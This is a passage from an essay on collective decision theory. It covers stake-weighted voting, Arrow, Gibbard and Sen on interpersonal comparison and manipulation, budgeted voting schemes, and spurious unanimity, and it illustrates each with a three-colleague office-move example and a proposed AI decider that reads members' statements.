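Let $I_i(x)$ measure how well option $x$ serves member $i$'s interests. Let $f$ be an increasing, concave function, so that an extra unit of $I_i$ counts for less the better off member $i$ already is. Brighouse and Fleurbaey judge options by the sum of $f(I_i(x))$ over all members. Philosophers call such a standard *prioritarian* because it gives priority to gains for the worse off.

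When the group compares $x$ with $y$, member $i$'s vote gets the weight $|f(I_i(x)) - f(I_i(y))|$. By the theorem, if everyone votes according to their own interests, weighted majority voting ranks the options exactly as the sum $\sum_i f(I_i(\cdot))$ does.

The proof takes one step. Option $x$ beats $y$ when the people who fare better under $x$ have more total weight than the people who fare better under $y$:

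$$\sum_{i:\,I_i(x)>I_i(y)} \big[f(I_i(x))-f(I_i(y))\big] \;>\; \sum_{i:\,I_i(y)>I_i(x)} \big[f(I_i(y))-f(I_i(x))\big]$$

Moving the right-hand side to the left gives $\sum_i f(I_i(x)) > \sum_i f(I_i(y))$.

Suppose $f$ is the square root and the interests in the office case are as follows.

| | Interests at North | Interests at South | Root at North | Root at South | Weight | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
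| Ana | 100 | 81 | 10 | 9 | 1 | North |
| Ben | 100 | 81 | 10 | 9 | 1 | North |
| Chloe | 25 | 64 | 5 | 8 | 3 | South |
| Total | 225 | 226 | 25 | 26 | | |

South wins by 3 votes to 2, which matches the totals of 26 and 25. Without the square root, the weights would be 19, 19 and 39, and South would win by one point. If South's score for Ana and Ben were 80 instead of 81, North would win without the square root, but South would still win with it. The outcome can therefore depend on $f$, and choosing $f$ means deciding how much priority the worse off deserve.

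The ranking can't contain a cycle, as majority preferences sometimes do, because it orders the options by a single score for each. Arrow's theorem doesn't rule this out, because the weights rely on the comparisons between people that Arrow considered meaningless.

Weighted voting also meets every condition of May's theorem except ballot-level anonymity, provided the circumstances are fixed and everyone has something at stake. It gives one result for every profile, and a gain in support never hurts an option. Reversing all the votes reverses the result, because a member's weight is the same whichever way she votes. Ballot-level anonymity fails because the result can change if two members with different weights exchange only their votes. Text-level anonymity still holds, because if Ana and Chloe exchanged whole statements, the weights would move with them.

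### Weight is not the same as power

Chloe has three of the five votes, so she decides between North and South whatever Ana and Ben want. She is a dictator for this pair of offices, even though she has only 60 percent of the stakes.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey acknowledge that a voter's power may not be proportional to their weight. For example, a voter with one vote who faces three voters with two votes each can never change the result. They reply that the gap matters little in large electorates, and that proportionality is a guideline rather than an exact formula. This reply is less reassuring for an office of three. A lottery that gave Ana and Ben each a 1 in 5 chance of deciding, and Chloe a 3 in 5 chance, would make power exactly proportional to weight, but it would send Chloe to the office without a lift two times in five.

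The theorem limits Chloe's power because it requires a separate weight for every pair of options. Suppose a third office, East, also has a lift and suits her exactly as well as South. Her weight between East and South is zero, so Ana and Ben choose between them. A decider that gave Chloe triple weight on every pair would let her settle that choice too, even though it makes no difference to her.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that people still need to vote when the stakes are known, because stakes show how much a decision matters to somebody but not which option she wants. A decider that reads statements could estimate how well each member would fare in each office and ignore what they ask for, or it could estimate only how much each has at stake and let their stated preferences determine which option gets that weight. The ballot swap distinguishes the two. If Chloe votes for North despite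 the missing lift, the first decider still picks South, while the second counts her weight toward North.

Letting her do so has a drawback, because the theorem assumes that people vote according to their interests. Angell and Huseby imagine a disadvantaged voter who uses his extra weight to elect a president whose policies make him worse off. Being worse off gives him still more weight at the next election, which he uses in the same way. Brighouse and Fleurbaey hope that discussion before the vote will correct factual mistakes, and they see nothing wrong with people acting on beliefs that are reasonable but disputed. This suggests that a decider should tell Chloe about any error in her statement and ask her again, rather than vote on her behalf.

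### The case for equal votes

The political philosopher Thomas Christiano also starts from the idea that everyone's interests matter equally. People disagree about what equal treatment requires, so Christiano (2011), in *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality*, argues that a society must treat its members as equals in a way each of them can see. An equal say meets this condition. Ana can see that she and Chloe each have one vote without accepting anyone's theory of justice or estimate of Chloe's needs.

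But Christiano calls egalitarian methods inherently just only where people have equal stakes. He thinks stakes are close to equal in many modern states, because nearly all of a citizen's basic interests depend on the same laws, schools and courts. His view is therefore closer to Brighouse and Fleurbaey's than it first appears. Lefkowitz (2016), in *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance*, argues that Christiano would have to call international law illegitimate if it came from equal votes despite unequal stakes.

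However, *Global Democracy* (Oxford University Press, 2019), a textbook case study, requires only that stakes be roughly equal across all the issues a group decides, not on each one. Chloe has more at stake in the choice of office, but Ana may have more at stake in working hours. If such differences even out, equal votes on everything can be fair. This is a good argument for equal votes in a team that will use the same decider for years, but it can't justify them in a single decision about a move.

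It also doesn't help if the same person repeatedly has the most to lose. Chloe could be outvoted on the office, then the summer party venue, then the furniture. Christiano holds that a *persistent minority*, a group that almost never gets its way, is not being publicly treated as equal. He suggests giving such groups partial autonomy or strong rights to be consulted. Giving Chloe a veto over rooms she can't enter would be a small version of this, and it requires no weights.

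The philosophers Elizabeth Anderson and Niko Kolodny also object that unequal voting weights would make citizens relate to one another as unequals. *Differential Voting Weights and Relational Egalitarianism* replies that people with unequal votes can still relate as moral and social equals, and that unequal weights are sometimes more just. The reply seems right when the weights change from one decision to the next, because giving Chloe more say about lifts doesn't make anyone her inferior. It would be harder to accept one person permanently having a triple vote.

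I think visibility is the stronger objection, and Brighouse and Fleurbaey accept something close to it. They would let power vary with moral competence only where people can defend the measure in public, which permits a voting age but not ranking adults by their moral judgment. By the same test, a wheelchair user in a building without a lift could get extra weight, because anyone can check those facts, but a decider could not declare that ten minutes matter 1.4 times as much to Ana as to Ben.

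### Two rival ways to set the weights

Goodin and Tanasoca (2014), in *Double Voting*, want everyone to have equal power over the world through voting. Each person would receive the same total voting power and divide it among the decisions that affect her. Chloe could use most of hers on the office and have little left for the working hours. Goodin and Tanasoca object to giving people more votes for having more interests, because someone with property in several places would then have more power than someone with property in one.

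Angell and Huseby prefer to set each person's weight separately for every decision, in proportion to how much the decision affects them. They argue that having a large sum of money at stake doesn't necessarily mean being greatly affected, and that a billionaire's investment may matter less than a site on which a few poor people's way of life depends. They concede that some rich people will sometimes have more influence in total than some poor people.

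They object to equalizing total power mainly because it treats votes as valuable for their own sake. Suppose Albert votes in France and Brita in Sweden, and both fall in love with people in Australia. Australian border rules now affect them equally. But French votes have more influence on the world than Swedish ones, so equalizing total power would require giving Albert less say than Brita in Australia, which seems unfair.

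Flanigan, Procaccia and Wang (2024), in *Voters with Stakes Can Ward Off Bad Candidates*, analyze a system in which voters choose a weight for their vote in each of several elections, and the squares of each voter's weights may add up to at most 1. Under some simplifying assumptions about how people vote, each person's weights end up proportional to their stakes. Suppose Chloe has stakes of 4 in the office and 3 in the party venue, while Ana has stakes of 0.4 and 0.3. Both choose weights of 0.8 and 0.6, which reflect that the office matters more to each of them but not that Chloe's stakes are ten times larger. The system works well only if the organizers choose issues that balance people's total stakes, for example by putting public transport and potholes on the same ballot.

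Giving every member the same total therefore suits a team whose members have different priorities but similar amounts at stake overall. Unlike separate weights, it doesn't help a member for whom nearly everything is at stake.

Angell and Huseby also criticize Brighouse and Fleurbaey, whom they read as weighting people by how far they fall short of what justice entitles them to. Someone who falls slightly short but is barely affected by the decision could then outweigh someone whose life plans depend on it. The theorem's weights avoid this problem. If the choice of office moved a badly off colleague only from 25 to 26, his weight would be about 0.1, a tenth of Ana's.

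Their other criticism, which is harder to answer, is that people disagree about justice, and anyone who builds one view of it into the weights settles that disagreement without asking them. This applies to the choice of $f$. With the square root, a rise from 1 to 4 counts for as much as a rise from 81 to 100, and Ana might reasonably ask who decided that. Angell and Huseby face the same question, since they suggest that autonomy matters more for people who have little of it. A model that infers the weights also adopts some $f$, without disclosing it.

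### How accurate do the estimates have to be?

Flanigan and colleagues show how much a group can lose by ignoring stakes. In their example, a city votes on allowing taller buildings. Acceptance is worth 100 to each of the 10 percent of residents who rent and might lose their homes. Rejection is worth 1 to each of the other 90 percent, homeowners who worry about property values. The proposal fails by 90 percent to 10, although acceptance would have produced about eleven times as much total welfare. This ratio has no upper limit for rules that use only rankings and don't involve chance.

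Rough estimates of members' stakes already help a great deal. Flanigan and colleagues prove that if the estimates overstate some members' stakes by up to a factor $d$ relative to others', the ratio of the best option's total welfare to the winner's is at most $d$ times what it would be with exact stakes. With two options and exact stakes, the better option always wins, so the ratio is 1. If the estimates are off by a factor of two, the winner therefore still provides at least half the better option's total welfare.

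In the office example, the loss is much smaller. If the decider halves Chloe's weight to 1.5, North wins by 2 votes to 1.5, and the total of the square roots is 25 instead of 26. But Chloe's own interests fall from 64 to 25, so a guarantee about totals offers her little protection.

With more than two options, it isn't clear what to estimate as a member's stake. Flanigan and colleagues ask who has more at stake, someone who values three options at 1, 1 and 0 or someone who values them at 1, 0 and 0. Giving each member a separate weight for every pair of options avoids the question, but a choice among five offices then requires ten weights per member. A single weight per member is simpler. Setting it to the difference in value between her best and worst options works fairly well, even in the worst case, if the group picks the option with the most weighted first choices. Most other common voting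 rules have no such guarantee, even with perfect information about stakes.

*The Axiom of Consent* (Farzulla, 2026) lists further difficulties. Stakes can have several dimensions with no common scale, and money is a poor measure of dignity or irreversible harm. People may report their stakes strategically or not at all, and Farzulla insists that silence doesn't reduce anyone's stake to zero. Silence is a serious problem for a decider that has only text. Chloe may not want to discuss her health with her colleagues, and if she writes only "South, if that's all right with everyone", her statement conveys just a mild preference.

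Farzulla suggests checking whether a result survives every plausible set of weights. Suppose Chloe's weight could be anywhere from 2.5 to 6, and Ana's and Ben's from 0.5 to 1.2 each. South wins even in its least favorable case, by 2.5 to 2.4, so the group doesn't need exact weights. If Ana's and Ben's weights could be as high as 1.5, North might win by 3 to 2.5, and the winner would depend on the exact weights. Some interests shouldn't be weighed at all. If the group regards access to one's workplace as a right, it should exclude North first and then vote on the remaining options. Otherwise, enough people with short commutes could outweigh that right.

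### Equal weights, agreed weights or inferred weights

A group can count everyone equally, agree on weights before it knows the options, or let the model infer weights from the statements. The table compares the three in invented cases. The agreed rule gives triple weight to a member who can't physically use one of the offices, and the group keeps a confidential record of access needs. The model interprets the statements accurately but has no other information about the members.

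| Case | Option that serves the members' interests best | Equal weights | Agreed weights | Inferred weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chloe explains that North has no lift | South | North | South | South |
| Both offices have lifts, and Chloe likes the café near South | North | North | North | North |
| Chloe needs the lift but doesn't mention it | South | North | South | North |
| Both offices have lifts. Ben has a restraining order against someone next door to South, and the others slightly prefer South | North | South | South | North |

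Equal weights do worst in these cases, but these are cases where somebody has an unusual amount to lose. In an ordinary dispute about commutes and cafés, equal weights are usually good enough, and nobody has to reveal anything private or trust a model's judgment. They are also the easiest to check, since anyone can count the votes.

Agreed weights can protect Chloe even when she keeps quiet. Some evidence suggests that people accept such weights when they can see the reason for them. *Egalitarian vs. proportional voting in various contexts* (Dimdins, Montgomery and Norell, 2011) asked 102 students in Latvia to judge voting schemes for a construction project, some of which gave more votes to residents with more at stake. The students rated these proportional schemes more favorably when they had more information about the stakes. In another experiment, 30 students in Stockholm could spread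 their votes over ten issues as they wished. They rated this about as fair as having one vote per issue, and the results were the same on all ten issues. Because these students were judging hypothetical cases, Ana and Ben may be less accepting when they stand to lose an actual office.

If the group votes on the weights, Ana and Ben can outvote Chloe, just as they can when it votes on the grounds. Weighting that vote by stakes doesn't help, because the group would need the weights before it could vote.

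Inferred weights are the most flexible and the hardest to check. They resemble a proposal in *Proportionality in its place* (Tanasoca, 2025), in which each citizen weighs everyone's claims by their stakes when deciding how to vote, and all votes then count equally. One citizen's misjudgment of Chloe's needs would then affect only one vote among many. But a decider does all the weighing itself, so the same misjudgment determines the result.

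For most groups, the best arrangement is probably to weight members equally, with a short list of agreed exceptions similar to the admissible grounds above, and to let the model decide only whether an exception applies. If something comes up that nobody anticipated, such as Ben's restraining order, the model could ask the group whether to add it to the list, without revealing more than Ben allows. It could not invent a weight of its own. This process is slower and will sometimes reach a worse result than a model that weighs everything correctly, but Ana and Ben cannot tell such a model from one that weighs things badly.

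## Deciding whether strength of feeling should count

Other people can check much of what a member writes about her stakes, such as whether a building has a lift, but they can't check how strongly she feels in the same way. Arrow designed his conditions to exclude strength of feeling. Yet people usually convey it when they explain what they want, and a model can easily give "I would hate to work in North" more weight than "North isn't my favorite".

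Rankings are *ordinal*, which means they record that Chloe prefers South to North but not by how much. *Cardinal* preferences also record the sizes of the gaps. They could show, for example, that Chloe minds getting North instead of South twice as much as getting South instead of East. But they don't show whether the gap between two options is bigger for Chloe than for Ana. Showing that requires comparing strength of feeling between people, and most of the dispute is about whether anyone can do this.

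### Why Arrow used only rankings

Until the 1930s, many economists followed the philosopher Jeremy Bentham and judged policies by the total of everyone's utility. Sen (1999) describes in his Nobel lecture, *The Possibility of Social Choice*, how the economist Lionel Robbins persuaded most economists to stop. Influenced by philosophers who distrusted unverifiable claims, Robbins argued that comparing two people's satisfactions had no scientific basis, because "every mind is inscrutable to every other mind". This left economists with the Pareto principle, which can't rank North and South when Ana wants North and Chloe wants South. Arrow accepted this consensus when he wrote his conditions.

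Sen replies that Arrow's impossibility result arises because the rule is given too little information. Votes can't show who is better off than whom, and they leave out anyone who doesn't vote. Arrow's conditions together also entail ballot-level neutrality, so a rule can't make up for the missing information by looking at what the options are. Sen calls "neutrality" "a somewhat flattering name" for a restriction on information.

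However, his complaint is about judgments of how well off a society is, and he finds voting "entirely natural" for committee decisions. The three colleagues can therefore accept everything he says about information and still prefer to vote.

### What comparable ratings make possible

Suppose the colleagues rate each office from 0 to 10.

| | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Total | Lowest rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
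| North | 9 | 9 | 2 | 20 | 2 |
| South | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 | 6 |

The *sum rule* chooses the option with the highest total, which is North. The *worst-off rule* chooses the option whose lowest rating is highest, which is South.

Each rule assumes that certain comparisons between people make sense. We can find out which by changing the numbers in ways that shouldn't matter, like converting a temperature from Celsius to Fahrenheit. If each member's ratings are on a private scale, doubling Chloe's ratings to 4 and 12 adds no information, but it changes the sum rule's winner to South, by 24 to 22. The sum rule therefore needs a unit that everyone shares. The table below follows the classification in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

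| What we can compare between members | Changes that must not affect the result | Rule this permits |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Multiplying one member's ratings, or adding a constant to them | Neither of the two |
| Levels: who is worse off | Stretching everyone's ratings in the same way, keeping their order | Worst-off rule |
| Gains and losses: who would lose more | Multiplying everyone's ratings by one number, and adding a different constant for each member | Sum rule |
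| Who falls below an agreed line | Stretching each member's ratings separately, without moving the line | Choosing the option with the fewest members below the line |

If only levels are comparable, we may replace every 9 with a 7, because this doesn't change the order of the ratings. The worst-off rule still picks South, but the sum rule switches to South by 18 to 16. If only gains and losses are comparable, we may add 10 to both of Chloe's ratings. North still wins the sum by two points, but its lowest rating is now 9 and South's is 6, so the worst-off rule switches to North.

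Sen proved that Arrow's impossibility still holds for cardinal ratings if they can't be compared between persons. This is because the independence condition requires the group's ranking of any two options to depend only on how people rate those two. Multiplying and adding a constant can turn Chloe's ratings of 2 and 6 into 0 and 10, or any other pair in the same order. So for any two options, her ratings add no information to her ranking.

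Comparable ratings remove the impossibility, and only the independence condition needs a substantial restatement. The group's ranking of two options must still depend only on members' views of those two, but it can now use how members rate them, not just how they rank them. The other conditions barely change. The Pareto principle, for example, now applies when everyone rates one option above another. The sum rule and the worst-off rule both satisfy all the conditions for any number of options.

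The two rules leave little room for compromise. The economists Robert Deschamps and Louis Gevers assumed that levels, gains and losses are all comparable and added two conditions to Arrow's (with anonymity in place of non-dictatorship, and a slightly stronger Pareto principle). The ratings of members who are indifferent between all the options must not matter, and the person who will be best off anyway must not always get her way. Only two kinds of rule meet all these conditions. One agrees with the sum rule except perhaps when totals are tied. The other is the worst-off rule, with ties settled by the second-worst-off member, then the third, and so on. Roberts (2006), in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, also concludes that such rules must be insensitive to a range of distributional issues, even with this much comparability. The square roots in the previous section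 also need a meaningful zero, because adding the same large number to everyone's interests can change which office is chosen.

Both rules can go badly wrong. Sen points out that the sum rule gives less to somebody who gets less enjoyment from the same resources, for instance because of a disability. If Chloe's chronic pain means she benefits less from every improvement, the sum rule gives the improvements to Ana and Ben. The worst-off rule can make others lose a great deal so that the worst-off person gains very little. If Chloe rated North 5 instead of 2, the worst-off rule would still pick South, which takes three points each from Ana and Ben to give Chloe one.

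The last row of the table, which counts the people below a line, is useful for choosing an office, even though the encyclopedia presents it as a rather simplistic measure of poverty. If the line is "able to work there" and a majority vote settles ties, then with two offices it is the same as the earlier rule, which follows the majority unless a member can't use a building. That rule doesn't require comparing how much people like anything.

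### When members exaggerate

So far the ratings have been honest. Now suppose Chloe reports 0 for North and 10 for South, although her true ratings are still 2 and 6. South wins by 22 to 18, and she gets the office she wanted. She couldn't gain by misreporting in a majority vote between the two offices, because her only alternatives to voting for South would be to vote for North or abstain, and neither would help her.

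Under the sum rule, every member has an incentive to exaggerate. Whatever the others report, a member who prefers North can't do better than to give North 10 and South 0. If all three exaggerate fully, North gets 20 points and South gets 10, the same result as majority voting. Exaggeration helps only while someone else is honest, and the sum rule then favors whoever exaggerates most.

The worst-off rule is no safer from exaggeration. If Ana reports 0 for South, South's lowest rating drops to 0 and North wins with a lowest rating of 2. If Chloe then reports 0 for North, the options tie and the rule can't decide. Anyone can bring an option's lowest rating down to 0 by claiming they would be miserable there.

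Free text does not avoid the problem, even if a story is harder to inflate than a number. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, proved a theorem about any procedure without chance in which people's actions determine an outcome. Such a procedure, which he called a *game form*, is a function $g: S_1 \times \cdots \times S_n \to X$, where $S_i$ contains everything that member $i$ can do and $X$ contains the outcomes. $S_i$ is the set of ballots for a vote, and the set of all texts that member $i$ could write for a decider.

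A message is *dominant* for a member if it gets her a result at least as good as any other message would, whatever the others write. Gibbard proved that if a procedure has at least three possible outcomes, and every member has a dominant message whatever her preferences are, then one member is a dictator. A dictator can bring about any of the possible outcomes by choosing a suitable message, whatever the others write. The theorem doesn't require messages to be rankings or numbers, or to be honest, so it also applies to free text.

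Vlek (2009) sketches the proof in *Allan Gibbard*, a set of lecture slides. The proof assumes that everyone always has a dominant message. Choosing a dominant message for each ranking a member might have turns the procedure into a voting rule, since rankings lead to messages and messages lead to an outcome. The group counts as preferring $x$ to $y$ if $x$ wins when both are moved to the top of everyone's ranking with their order unchanged. Gibbard shows that these comparisons form a group ranking that satisfies all of Arrow's conditions except non-dictatorship. By Arrow's theorem, that ranking has a dictator, who is also a dictator in the original procedure.

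Adding a third office shows why the sum rule fails. Ana likes North best, then East, then South, and she gives North 10 and South 0. What should she give East?

| Ben's and Chloe's combined ratings | North | East | South | What Ana should give East |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If they mostly dislike North | 0 | 10 | 15 | More than 5, so that East beats South |
| If they mostly dislike South | 10 | 15 | 0 | Less than 5, so that North beats East |

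No single rating is right in both cases, so Ana has to guess what the others will report. She faces a similar problem with a decider that reads essays, because praising East helps her avoid South but may also keep her from getting North.

The theorem doesn't show that people will take advantage of this. Vlek lists ignorance, integrity and stupidity as reasons they might not. For some voting rules, finding the best false ballot also takes too much computation to be practical. Some strategic voting is harmless. The philosophers Keith Dowding and Martin van Hees call it sincere when a voter backs a compromise that she prefers to the likely winner, as Ana does when she talks up East to avoid South.

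These reassurances are weakest when the group has two options and the decider weighs feelings. Ana doesn't need to know anything about the others to see that sounding more upset can only help her, at least if the decider believes her. Gibbard's theorem does not apply to majority voting between two options, so the incentive to exaggerate here comes from weighing feelings.

A group can try to measure this incentive. In research on learned auctions, a participant's *regret* is the most she could have gained by misreporting while everyone else's reports stayed the same. In the office case, Chloe's regret under the sum rule is 4, because exaggerating gets her an office she rates 6 instead of one she rates 2. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, warn that such estimates can be too low, because they depend on how well the tester searches for profitable misreports.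 A decider that looks safe in testing can therefore fail when someone searches harder for a profitable misreport. The tester's search is probably even less complete for free text, where a misreport can be any paragraph.

### Does randomness help?

The 1973 theorem covers only procedures that don't involve chance, but a language model may answer the same statements differently on different runs. In *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, Gibbard (1977) studied procedures in which ranked ballots determine each option's probability of winning. Nobody can manipulate such a procedure if a false ranking never raises a voter's expected utility.

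Gibbard gives some examples that pass. The group can draw a ballot from a hat and adopt its first choice. It can draw two options at random and hold a majority vote between them. Or it can toss a coin to decide which of these methods to use. Gibbard calls these examples unattractive, then proves that every scheme that passes must amount to a lottery among schemes in which either a single voter has all the influence or only two fixed options can win.

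A choice among three offices shows the drawbacks. If everyone ranks East first and the group draws two offices at random, East loses whenever the draw is North and South, which happens one time in three. A scheme that never picks an option when everyone prefers another must be a lottery among dictators, such as drawing a ballot from a hat. Drawing a ballot gives Chloe a one in three chance of getting her way, however strong or weak her reasons are.

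Even that lottery can leave everyone worse off than another choice would. Suppose Ben is away, Ana rates North 10, East 9 and South 0, and Chloe rates South 10, East 9 and North 0. Drawing one of their ballots at random gives each of them an average of 5, while choosing East would give both 9. Gibbard proved that with three or more options, only a plain dictatorship is immune to manipulation and never produces a lottery that everyone would trade for another.

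The 1977 theorem covers only ranked ballots. *Straightforwardness of Game Forms with Lotteries as Outcomes* (Gibbard, 1978) extends the analysis to any finite set of messages, which includes written statements because there are finitely many texts below any given length. So randomness removes the incentive to write tactically only if the procedure works like one of these lotteries. A model's answers vary because of how it samples words, which is very different from drawing a ballot at random.

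### Ways to discourage exaggeration

A simple remedy is to *rescale* everyone's ratings so that each member's favorite gets 10 and her least favorite gets 0. Chloe then gains nothing by reporting 0 and 10, because everyone's ratings already have that range. With two offices, however, this is majority voting, which ignores intensity. With three offices, the middle rating still matters, but members still have an incentive to misreport it. In the example above, Ana's ratings already ran from 0 to 10, and she still had to guess what to give East.

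Rescaling also lets an irrelevant option change the result. Suppose a fourth office, West, is added to the original ratings, and Ana and Ben rate it 0 while Chloe rates it 5. Ana's and Ben's rescaled ratings of South rise from 0 to about 6.7, because West is now their lowest-rated office. North still has 20 points, but South goes from 10 to about 23 and wins. West gets only 7.5. This violates even the restated independence condition, and it gives an advantage to anyone who can add a bad option to the list.

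The philosopher Daniel Hausman objects to rescaling on moral grounds. It treats everybody's best option as equally good for them, so a person who is content with cheap food counts as no better off than someone whom only caviar satisfies. In the office, rescaling gives Ana's ten minutes as much weight as Chloe's lift. This favors members to whom little matters and puts Chloe at a disadvantage.

The group could also compare the options by their median (middle) rating instead of their total. North's ratings of 9, 9 and 2 have a median of 9, and South's median is 6, so North wins. If Chloe switches to 0 and 10, both medians stay the same. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the mathematicians Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki proved that, under a few further conditions, only the median and closely related rules stop members from pulling a collective *grade* towards their own by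 exaggerating. But they acknowledge that this protection can fail when the group uses the grades to pick a winner. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe rate North 5, 8 and 3 and South 4, 7 and 9, in that order. South wins with a median of 7 against 5. If Ana raises North from 5 to 10, North's median becomes 8 and North wins. The median also disregards a minority's strong feelings almost as thoroughly as majority voting does, so it protects against Chloe's exaggeration but gives little weight to her real complaint.

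Under a *limited budget*, members can put more weight on one decision only by giving up influence on others. Casella (2005) proposes storable votes for committees that meet repeatedly, where each member gets one new vote per meeting and can save it. If Chloe abstains at two meetings while Ana and Ben vote, she has three votes at the next one, and they have two between them. She can then win the choice of office, but only because she gave up her say on two other decisions.

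*Minorities and Storable Votes*, by Casella, Palfrey and Riezman, finds that the majority can usually still outvote the minority. The minority wins only when it cares a lot and the majority cares little, so total welfare falls only slightly or even rises. The best strategy is hard to calculate, but that may not matter much in practice. *An Experimental Study of Storable Votes*, by Casella, Gelman and Palfrey, found that people in the laboratory spent more votes on issues they cared about more. Their choices weren't optimal, but the results were nearly as good as the theory predicts.

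Evidence from outside the laboratory also supports a simpler version, in which each voter gets one bonus vote to use in any one of several elections. Casella, Ehrenberg and colleagues (2008), in *Protecting Minorities in Binary Elections*, used people's reported preferences to simulate elections with and without the bonus. When the minority felt particularly strongly, it had a 15 to 30 percent chance of winning at least one election. When it did win, there was an 85 to 95 percent chance that total welfare rose. If both sides felt equally strongly, the benefit was smaller and less reliable. These welfare figures depend on the assumption that researchers can compare reported intensities between people, which Robbins denied.

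*Quadratic voting* limits the sum of the squares of a member's votes, as in the system that Flanigan and colleagues analyze. Casting $v$ votes on an issue uses $v^2$ credits, so each extra vote on the same issue takes more credits than the last. Suppose everyone has 100 credits for five issues, and Chloe spends all of hers on the office, which gives her 10 votes. If Ana and Ben spread theirs evenly, each gets about 4.5 votes per issue, so Chloe wins by 10 to about 9. If each vote used one credit, she would win by 100 to 40, and a member who cared about only one issue could override much larger majorities. The credits should not be for sale, because a rich member could then buy more influence without caring any more than the others.

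Budgets favor people who care mainly about one thing. Like the equal totals that Goodin and Tanasoca propose, they do little for a member with a lot at stake in every decision. They don't help in a single decision, because everyone uses their whole budget and the result is a majority vote again. A budget also limits only the numbers that members submit. If the decider also reads their texts and responds to the adjectives, members can add emphasis without using any of their budget.

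The remaining approach is to *ask for facts* instead of feelings. Sen argues that comparisons between people can be about their resources, or what they are able to do with them, rather than their mental states. Such comparisons are closer to stakes. A decider could ask how long each member's journey takes and whether she can reach her desk, and ignore how she feels about either.

If the weights depend only on checked facts, a member can't increase hers by sounding upset. With two options, she then does best to vote for the office she prefers. With three or more, Gibbard's theorem still applies to the votes themselves, so some tactical voting remains possible. Ana might still back East to avoid South, but she couldn't increase her vote's weight by calling ten minutes a catastrophe.

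*Beyond Self-Resolution* (Della Penna, 2026) describes a way to handle such facts, though for paid advice and not for group decisions. The system first turns each free-text report into a record of specific claims, with their sources and assumptions. People can still read the persuasive language, but it doesn't become official evidence. For the office, the record might contain "North has no lift" with a link to the floor plan, and leave out the word "appalling".

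Somebody has to check the facts, and members may have to disclose things they would rather keep private. Relying on facts also favors people whose problems are documented. A floor plan shows that a building has no lift, but there may be no record of Ben's dread of open-plan offices, even though he could suffer from it every day.

### Does "I would hate it" mean the same thing from everyone?

All of this assumes that members have something to exaggerate, which Robbins would have denied. If nobody can compare Ana's feelings with Chloe's, then "I would hate it" and "I'd rather not" show only which office each prefers.

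The best argument that such words are comparable starts with the philosopher Donald Davidson's claim, cited by Sen, that we can hardly understand much about other people's minds without comparing them to our own. If Ben understands what Chloe means by "hate", he has already made a rough comparison. Rough comparisons are often enough. We don't need an exact scale of happiness to accept Sen's example that the emperor Nero presumably gained less from burning Rome than all the other Romans together lost.

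Words can also carry more information than rankings without being numbers. Someone who calls North good and South acceptable ranks them the same way as someone who calls North good and South terrible, but has told us something different. Arrow came to accept this late in life. In a 2012 interview quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on his theorem, he said that letting voters call options good or bad "changes the nature of voting" and that his theorem had not included it.

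The argument against counting strength of feeling is that people's words, though meaningful, may not mean the same thing from everyone. Ana might say she hates a slow elevator, while Chloe might use "hate" only for something as serious as a fire in the building. Balinski and Laraki insist that people who grade options must share a "common language" of grades, but they don't define this precisely. The philosopher Michael Morreau showed that without one, if people may have very different thresholds for using each grade, their grades contain no more information than their rankings, and a close relative of Arrow's impossibility returns.

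A decider might correct for this by learning each member's habits. If Ana has said she hates every proposal for two years, her next "hate" could count for less. But this violates text-level anonymity unless the group accepts past statements as an admissible ground. It would also teach members to complain rarely and save their strongest words for the decisions they most want to win. Storable votes create a similar incentive, but there the group has agreed how much future influence a member gives up by using them.

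Even if everyone used words in the same way, their reported feelings could still mislead a decider, and Sen considers this problem more important. People who have been deprived for a long time often adjust by learning to want less and to take pleasure in small things, so their reports can be honest and comparable but still misleading. Chloe may write that North would be "a bit awkward" because most buildings have been worse. A decider that measured her feelings accurately would then give her less weight because she has been treated badly in the past.

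The argument for comparability seems to me strong enough for extreme cases, but not for close ones. A reader who can't tell dread from mild annoyance hasn't understood the statement, and ignoring the difference would discard much of what people write. But 20 to 18 is a close case, and no reading of adjectives is reliable enough to settle it, especially when the members know that adjectives count. With two options, a group should therefore not let reported feelings override a majority by themselves. The decider can still use them to choose what to ask about. If Chloe writes that she would hate North, the decider should ask her why before it names an office, and it should ask the same of a member who writes only that North would be a bit awkward.

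## Deciding when unanimous agreement should bind

If Ana, Ben and Chloe all want North, the Pareto principle rules out South, and even people who reject majority rule usually accept that. But the principle applies to ballots without reasons. When members explain their choices, a decider may find that they agree on North only because they disagree about something else.

The economist and philosopher Philippe Mongin called this *spurious unanimity*. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2015), he imagines a poor, traditional country that could get a free bridge to a richer, fast-modernizing neighbor. Some of its people want the bridge because they expect foreign goods and customs to sweep away the old way of life. The rest want it because they expect only light traffic, which will make life more convenient and leave the old ways intact. Everyone wants the bridge, but the two groups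 can't both be right about what it will do.

Mongin argues that this agreement has no authority. Anyone who decides for a group needs a reason for the choice, and a bare preference isn't one. Preferring reading to exercise doesn't mean that someone should read instead of exercising, even if everyone shares that preference. So the reasons must come from what lies behind the preferences. When those reasons conflict, the decider needs a further principle to choose between them, and the Pareto principle doesn't supply one. Mongin's argument leaves open whether the country should build the bridge, and he doesn't assume that anyone is irrational.

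The weak point is the claim that a preference isn't a reason. When people vote, they can be exercising their authority to decide as well as reporting what they like. Mongin largely accepts this. He distinguishes the Pareto principle from democratic sovereignty, the idea that a group should carry out whatever its members unanimously decide, and he doubts that spurious agreement is enough to call democratic sovereignty into question. His argument therefore applies to a decider that judges what is best for the three colleagues, but has much less force against one that they asked to carry out their vote.

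### When both sides expect to win

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, give a starker example. Two gentlemen agree to fight a duel. Each values winning at 1, not fighting at 0 and losing, which is fatal, at −5. Fighting makes sense to each only if he puts his own chance of winning above five in six, so at least one of them is badly wrong, and they would not fight if they agreed on the odds.

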